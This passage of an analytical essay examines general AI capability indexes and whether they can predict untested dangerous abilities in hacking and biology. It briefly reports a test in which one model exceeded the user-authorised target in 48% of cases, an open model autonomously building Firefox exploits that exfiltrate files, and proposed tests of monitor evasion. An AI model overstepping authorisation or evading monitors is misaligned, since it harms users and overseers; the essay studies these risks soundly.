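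Much can depend on a small difference, as Anthropic's reports show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A capability index cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the choice of analysis alone moves the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

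### Scales with natural units

Some measures of AI progress, such as pretraining loss, have units that no analyst had to invent. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its developers refine it by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, including that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

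The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, show how large the omission is. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their AECI values are 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but their AECI values are 127 and 142.5. Although GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, loss than o3, its AECI value is 12 points lower. Loss therefore has well-defined intervals but can rank models differently than their benchmark scores suggest.

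METR's time horizons are closer to what people care about, and minutes have a true zero. But if minutes measured amounts of capability, the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. That would be odd, so most analysts compare multiples and treat each doubling as an equal step.

Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of the time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty either. They compared each task's estimated difficulty for AI models with the time it takes people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship could flatten or steepen again if METR adds longer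 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their own item response model without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original time horizons, and matched them more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's exponential curve may therefore track ability on the Rasch scale, with minutes as labels for points on that scale.

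### What would make the acceleration more than a feature of the scale

For an instrumentalist, a bend in the index matters if accounting for it improves predictions. METR's trend line now rises by 29 AECI points a year, according to dprkay's reading of the graph. That implies a rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the best model scores 10% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the best score a year later should be 33% at the old rate and 67% at the new rate. Anyone can check which prediction is closer, whether or not a point measures a real amount of anything.

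A correct prediction of this kind would still be about benchmark scores, which the index summarises. An instrumentalist can say that AI itself is progressing faster only if the bend predicts something outside the scale, such as how soon models will finish projects they cannot finish now. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work.

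Revenue is measured in money, which has its own unit, and its growth seems to be accelerating. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Todd also finds that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. If one company has revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

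Some conclusions drawn using the index do not depend on how its points are spaced. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a higher ECI provides more research labour, which increases research effort and raises the ECI further. He judges the strength of each stage separately, and those judgements depend on the scale. If an analyst stretched the top of the index, each new point would provide less labour, but a given effort would produce more points. These changes cancel over the whole loop, so the spacing does not affect whether growth in research labour accelerates. An instrumentalist could measure the labour directly and drop the ECI from the argument.

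Cotra's estimate of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers depends more on the scale having equal steps. She starts from a doubling in the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. After accounting for computing power, she infers that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast. She then squares this to get a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. The AECI supports her starting point only if each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale. Squaring also magnifies any error, so if algorithms were improving 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast, the increase in labour would be about twofold rather than fourfold.

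A realist must show that the trait has quantitative structure, as well as that it exists. Even if a single trait causes all the scores, it may only rank models, in which case there is no fact about whether ability grew twice as fast in one period as in another. If the trait does have quantitative structure, one spacing of the scale is correct, and an analyst who chose a link function that gives a different spacing made a mistake.

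R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that the order of the results is enough to test whether scores depend only on capability minus difficulty. Suppose model P scores higher on test 2 than model Q does on test 1, and Q scores higher on test 3 than model R does on test 2. If every score is the same rising function of capability minus difficulty, then P must score higher on test 3 than R does on test 1. This follows from adding the two inequalities, since Q's capability and test 2's difficulty cancel out. If real scores broke this rule more often than chance would explain, no shared rising function of any shape could justify treating equal steps on the scale as equal gains in ability.

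The ECI's benchmarks would fail an even simpler requirement, that their order of difficulty be the same for all models. By the index's equation, a model at 140 does better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 does worse on WeirdML. METR's tasks are more suitable, because METR ran its models on the same set of tasks and a version of the Rasch model describes the results fairly well. Nguyen and Fithian still had to allow for models being unexpectedly good or bad at particular tasks, which a single ability score per model and a single difficulty score per task cannot capture. If METR's data passed Luce and Tukey's test, a realist would have evidence that the ability to complete software tasks can be measured in equal intervals, but would need the same result on much more varied tasks before claiming this for general capability.

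## What each reading permits one to say about untested dangerous abilities

Before releasing an AI model, a developer usually knows its general capability fairly well, but knows much less about whether it could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. Tests of such abilities are slow and expensive, and some would be dangerous to run in full. A general score costs little, so people use it to draw conclusions about abilities that nobody has tested:

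- The model is too weak to have the dangerous ability.
- The model is strong enough that we should presume it has the ability until a test shows otherwise.
- AI models will have the ability by a certain date.

A low score rules out a dangerous ability only if general capability is necessary for it, and a high score justifies presuming the ability only if general capability is nearly sufficient. Suppose an attack on a power station takes both strong general reasoning and detailed knowledge of one control system. A low score then rules out the attack, but a model with a high score may still lack the knowledge. Now suppose a model can either work out a dangerous procedure from general principles or repeat one from its training data. A high score then justifies presuming the ability, but a low score does not rule it out. To predict when an ability will appear, a forecaster has to know the level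 of general capability at which it appears and when models will reach that level.

### An invented hazard test

Suppose a hazard test is scored from 0 to 100, and experts agree that a model scoring 60 or more could do serious damage. Nobody has run the test on a new model, but the general factor predicts a score of 40. Earlier models' scores were normally distributed around their predicted scores, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A score of 60 is 20 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above the prediction, so the new model has about a 0.6% chance of reaching it.

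If developers have started giving some models specialised training in the subject, the scatter may double to 16 points. The line is then 1.25 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is about 11%, even though the general score has not changed. Specialised training would probably raise the average too, and if it added 8 points, the chance would be about 23%.

This problem remains even if the general factor and the hazard test have a correlation of 0.9, which leaves 19% of the variance in hazard scores unexplained. If hazard scores have a standard deviation of 18.4 points across all models, that correlation produces the 8-point scatter in the example, so the 0.6% already assumes a very close relationship. Doubling the scatter lowers the correlation to 0.72, which many researchers would still call strong.

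The experts may also have put the danger line in the wrong place. If their estimate of its position has a standard deviation of 6 points, the total standard deviation grows from 8 points to 10, and the chance of crossing the line rises from 0.6% to 2.3%.

The case for presuming a model dangerous depends less on the scatter when its predicted score is far above the line. A model with a predicted score of 75 has a 97% chance of crossing the line with the smaller scatter and 83% with the larger one. Predicting when the first dangerous model will appear also depends on how many models are released. If ten developers each release a model with a predicted score of 50, each model has an 11% chance of crossing the line, and the chance that at least one does is 67% if their deviations are independent. The true chance is probably lower because developers copy one another's methods, but the first dangerous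 model is still likely to appear before the typical model's predicted score reaches 60.

### How closely hacking ability has followed general capability

The best public evidence concerns computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines whether the model's hacking ability justified restricting access. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, a version of its index for security alone. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, the work of turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

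Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on the Cyber-ECI (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The trend is a straight line through Cyber-ECI values over time since early 2025, so being ahead of it shows that a model reached its score early, but not that its hacking ability was unusually high for its general capability.

Mythos Preview's general capability also seems to have arrived early. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluation, gives figures from the AECI, the company's internal general index. Anthropic's models gained 15.7 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and 67.4 points a year from there to Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the gain was about 11 points in two months. At the earlier rate, that gain would have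 taken between eight and nine months, so Mythos Preview was roughly six and a half months ahead on general capability. This figure is rough because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well. Still, the seven-month lead in exploit development is not evidence that hacking advanced faster than general capability, and may show that the two rose together.

A general advance can push one ability past a danger threshold while others stay below it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz judged that Mythos was roughly in line with past progress, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to make models larger. He still thought its security skills had become "quite scary". He did not think the same of its other abilities, though he could not be sure.

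#### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker also has to find flaws, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at this than earlier models. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was hard enough to separate the best models. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more.

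Other evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, but if AISLE is right, a low general score does not rule out the ability to recognise flaws, which is part of an attacker's work.

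The security results also varied with the test and the version of the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model continued earlier progress on short hacking puzzles but improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger. Some observers who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were looking at results from the early version, and others relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

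#### Comparing models with one another

Epoch AI gives general values for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in data from about May 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, of 23 October, give general values for two newer models, and security values for all four:

| Model | General index | Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 156 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 171 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 171 |

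From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, the general value rose by 13 points and the security value by 14. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the general value rose by 2 points and the security value by 5. Epoch AI has refitted the index since May, which moved some values by about two points, and some of the security values come from only a few tests. With those cautions, the general index tracked half a year's progress in hacking well, but tracked the change from one release to the next less well.

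Gaps between subjects can be just as large. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its value was six points higher for mathematics than for software engineering, which is nearly five months of progress at 15 points a year. An estimate of its hacking ability would therefore depend on which subject the estimator thought hacking resembled.

They would also get a different answer from another company's index. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra a general score of 61, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. In Lee's figures from Epoch AI, Astra was four points above Sol and two above Fable 5.1. According to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Sol had not reached that level,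 despite having the same Artificial Analysis score. Anyone who had used that score to decide whether Astra needed new security tests would have seen no reason to run them.

#### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on the general index. If hacking ability followed general capability closely, open-weight models should also be about four months behind in hacking.

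Open-weight models have lagged closed ones by somewhat longer in hacking than in general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a delay of 4 to 7 months for two models from earlier in 2026. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, at a time when Epoch AI put the general delay at three months.

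These figures aren't fully comparable, since Epoch AI's general delay is an average over time and the security figures concern particular models. The result also depends on the kind of security test. AISI found delays of four and five months on 70 short tasks, but almost seven months for GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It regards the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. A model may also fail a long attack because it can't keep to a plan, not because it lacks security skills. But none of the comparisons shows a shorter delay in security than in general, so someone who assumed that open-weight models catch up in hacking as fast as they do in general would probably predict their hacking abilities too early.

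A model can be behind the best ones and still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 has a Cyber-ECI value of 160, 11 points below the leaders. In offline experiments that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it studied Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws. With no human help, it built webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. It did this for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome.

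### Biology, and what a model tends to do

There is much less public evidence that would link a general score to dangerous biological abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes one kind of direct test in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The testers then compare the two groups' success rates.

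This test measures how much a model helps a person, which depends on much besides the model's general capability. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% succeed with it. The gain of 20 percentage points would shrink if the novices could already find the same instructions in a library, if they lacked the manual skill to follow them, or if the model refused to answer. Researchers would need to run the same trial with many models to calculate a scatter like the 8 points in the invented example, and each trial needs new participants.

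They could not fill the gap with results from computer security. AISI warns that its security tests support no inferences about other capabilities. Some AI tools for biology also fall outside general indexes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a specialised skill that no test of general capability would reveal. A rule that covered only models with high general scores would therefore miss any similar tool that was hazardous.

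A general score is also a poor guide to what a model tends to do with its abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target that the user has authorised. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol showed this dangerous behaviour in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, even though Astra is at least as capable on both general indexes and OpenAI classifies it as a better hacker.

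### What an instrumentalist can conclude

An instrumentalist has to support the 0.6% in the invented example with the record of earlier models. If developers have run the hazard test on 20 models and none scored 20 points above its prediction, the true chance could still be as high as 14% on that record alone, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.6% would take about 480 models with no such result. With only 20 models, the 0.6% depends on assuming that the scatter follows a bell curve even far from its centre, where there are no results to check the assumption.

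The new model must also resemble the old ones in the ways that matter for the hazard, including how people will use it. A Lyptus Research study, summarised by The Decoder, measured how long a hacking task AI models can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours when testers let it process two million tokens (short pieces of text) and 10.5 hours when they allowed ten million. Tests at two million tokens therefore do not show what the model could do for an attacker who can pay for ten million.

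If nobody has run the hazard test on any model, an instrumentalist has no scatter in test results from which to calculate a probability. They could count how often the first test of other dangerous abilities gave a result well above what general capability had suggested. That would indicate how often to expect surprises, but not where the danger line for the new ability lies. Evidence from computer security suggests that a forecaster should allow for deviations equivalent to several months of progress.

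Instrumentalists can often forecast when a dangerous ability will arrive without using the general factor. In the Lyptus study, the length of hacking task that models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If danger begins at 40 hours, the trend reaches that length in 21 months from a starting point of 3.1 hours, or in 11 months from 10.5 hours. With the study's slower doubling time of 9.8 months, measured since 2019, the longer wait becomes 36 months. This range is wide, but each assumption behind it concerns hacking, and testers can check it against hacking results.

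A forecast of general capability gives only the date at which models will reach a certain value. The forecaster still has to know which abilities come with that value, and people have had little success predicting this. After OpenAI published a graph of its models' pretraining loss, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the graph's scale (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

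### Whether realism permits bolder conclusions

Realists seem able to say more than instrumentalists about an untested dangerous ability, but, as for any new task, they need evidence both that general capability exists and that the ability depends on it.

The model's predicted score of 75 gives it a 97% chance of being dangerous if the hazard depends on general capability. Suppose a realist is certain that general capability exists but only 60% confident that the hazard depends on it. If the hazard doesn't depend on it, the general score is uninformative, and the realist falls back on a 10% chance. The overall probability is 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 10%, or 62%. An instrumentalist who had seen six out of ten similar predictions come true would give a similar probability. If new experiments raised the realist's confidence in the dependence to 95%, the probability would rise to 93%. The realist was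 certain throughout that general capability exists, so that certainty cannot explain the rise.

Knowledge of causes helps when a new model differs from all earlier ones. Suppose a developer removes every virology paper from a model's training data. An instrumentalist whose record includes only models trained on such papers has no comparable case. A realist who knows that the dangerous ability requires both general reasoning and knowledge of viruses can predict that the model will do worse on the hazard test than its general score suggests. This prediction is bolder than any the instrumentalist can make, but it depends on knowing what virology contributes, and someone who doubted that general capability exists could make it too.

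Realism can also lead to more caution, depending on what the realist thinks makes scores rise together. A realist who thinks the only cause is that developers pay for many separate abilities would expect specialised training to break the correlation. That person would widen the scatter from 8 points to 16 as soon as a company announced a security programme, and so would put the chance of danger at 11%. An instrumentalist who waited for the test results would keep using 0.6% until the larger deviations appeared. A realist who believes in a single shared ability might also keep using 0.6%, and with more confidence.

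The positions between the two readings still require evidence about the hazard. In Kane's procedure, testers state and evaluate every claim behind a use of a score. A company that wants to use the general index to skip a biological test must therefore show that weak models cannot help an attacker. If it wants to use the same index to restrict a strong model, it must show that strong models usually can. Evidence for one claim may not support the other. A deflationist would drop the general score and ask for the biological test.

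### When mistakes have unequal costs

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure we must be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. We want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know what is at stake.

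For dangerous abilities, the two views can be combined. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of restricting a harmless model and L the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

p > C / (C + L)

If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. In the invented example, it would release the model at 0.6% and restrict it at 11%. At 11% the model is still probably harmless, so the developer has reason to restrict it but not to tell the public that it is dangerous.

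A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses both options. If this makes the harm from a dangerous ability 200 times as large as the harm from restricting the model, the threshold for publishing falls to 0.5%. The 0.6% chance would then be low enough for a company to offer the model through its own service, but too high for it to publish the weights.

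A third option is to test the model directly. A test that always gave the right answer would be worth running if its burden were smaller than the expected loss from the better of the other two options. If releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, that limit is 12% of the loss from restricting a harmless model when the chance of danger is 0.6%, and 89% when the chance is 11%. Real tests are less valuable because they can miss abilities, as the results from the early version of Mythos Preview show. But even a fairly small chance of danger can justify a demanding test, so a general score is more useful for deciding which tests to run than for replacing them.

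So it is reasonable to presume danger on weaker evidence than one would need to rule it out. However, this depends on the relative harms of wrongly releasing and wrongly restricting a model, which no capability index measures, and restricting a model can also do great harm. Palo Alto Networks, one of the companies with access to Mythos Preview, said that such models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (searching for weaknesses by simulated attack) in less than three weeks. If keeping a model from defenders leaves many flaws unfixed, wrongly releasing it might be only 5 times as harmful as wrongly restricting it, instead of 20 times. The threshold for restricting it would then be 17%, and the developer should release the model even if the probability of danger is 11%.

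A presumption based only on general capability also becomes less useful as models improve, because it no longer distinguishes between new models once they are all above the threshold. A developer that adopts one should therefore say in advance which test result would lift it.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other in a related decision. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which requires deciding what work counts towards the limit. They would rather count work that does not speed up AI than miss work that does. Counting everything a company does would be safest on that principle, but they prefer a more complicated rule that would let companies use their remaining computing power for safety work.

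The date to prepare for also depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. If each month of being unprepared does 19 times as much harm as each month of preparing too soon, defenders should be ready by the date when there is a 5% chance that the danger has already arrived. For a forecast of 21 months with a standard deviation of 6 months, that means being ready within 11 months.

### General measures in safety decisions

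AI developers do not rely on general scores alone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The frameworks set out when the company will test for these capabilities and how the results affect its decisions. General measures are also useful for other purposes, such as deciding which models need closer attention and detecting faster progress.

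The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Training computation is a general measure, and it is a poor basis for the opposite conclusion, that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. A threshold at 10²⁶, the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, could therefore miss some of the strongest models.

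Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview used a general index, the AECI, to warn of faster progress. The company fitted two straight lines to the index values and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was 1.86 if the lines met at Claude Opus 4.5, 2.00 at Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.28 at Claude Opus 4.6. All three ratios justify a closer look, but they vary so widely that they help little in deciding how alarmed to be. The method also reflects the work that went into a model rather than what the model could contribute to later research. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by its human researchers.

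#### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits that would use a general measure, partly pretraining loss, to decide which models to delay. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan replies that Anthropic wants to collaborate on shared measures. But according to Faisal, Kaplan also says that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities and no upper bound.

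A very low loss may be a reason to presume that a model is capable, but a higher loss cannot show that it is safe, because reinforcement learning may have added a great deal of capability. A limit based only on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable despite its higher loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

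A developer could also raise the measured loss without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its score would be infinitely bad on text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

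A limit on pretraining could also make developers focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of giving models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Pachocki listed "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the problems with his proposal, which means a given loss value does not correspond to any particular danger. Larsen and colleagues don't find this very worrying. They already favour slowing AI down, because they think security, control of AI systems and society's preparations are all inadequate. For someone with that view, a general limit needs only to slow progress. But a government that wanted only to stop models from helping with biological weapons would need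 to know at what loss value that ability appears.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its faults, but they also want limits on improvements in training methods. Otherwise companies could keep discovering better methods while the proposed limit was in force, and then make very rapid progress if they broke it or if it ended.

#### Combining general and direct measures

Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a score for the finished model, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work within AI companies to check the figures for models the public cannot use. Lorica (2026) likewise thinks, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance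 measures.

Kaplan's combination makes sense on either reading of the general factor. An instrumentalist can use the ECI as an alarm if high values have usually come before dangerous results, and a realist can use it on the same basis without having shown that it measures a trait. Both can base the claim that a model can evade monitors on the direct test, without having to infer it from a general score.

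A limit based on the ECI would, however, give developers a reason to keep their scores down. They could leave out training that raises scores on public benchmarks and continue training for customers' work or for security. The new models would then differ from those that established the relationship between general scores and dangerous abilities. In the invented hazard test, a model might still have a predicted score of 40, but the 8-point scatter would no longer be a reliable guide to how far above 40 its actual score could be. The companies would have to repeat the hazard tests on models developed under the limit.
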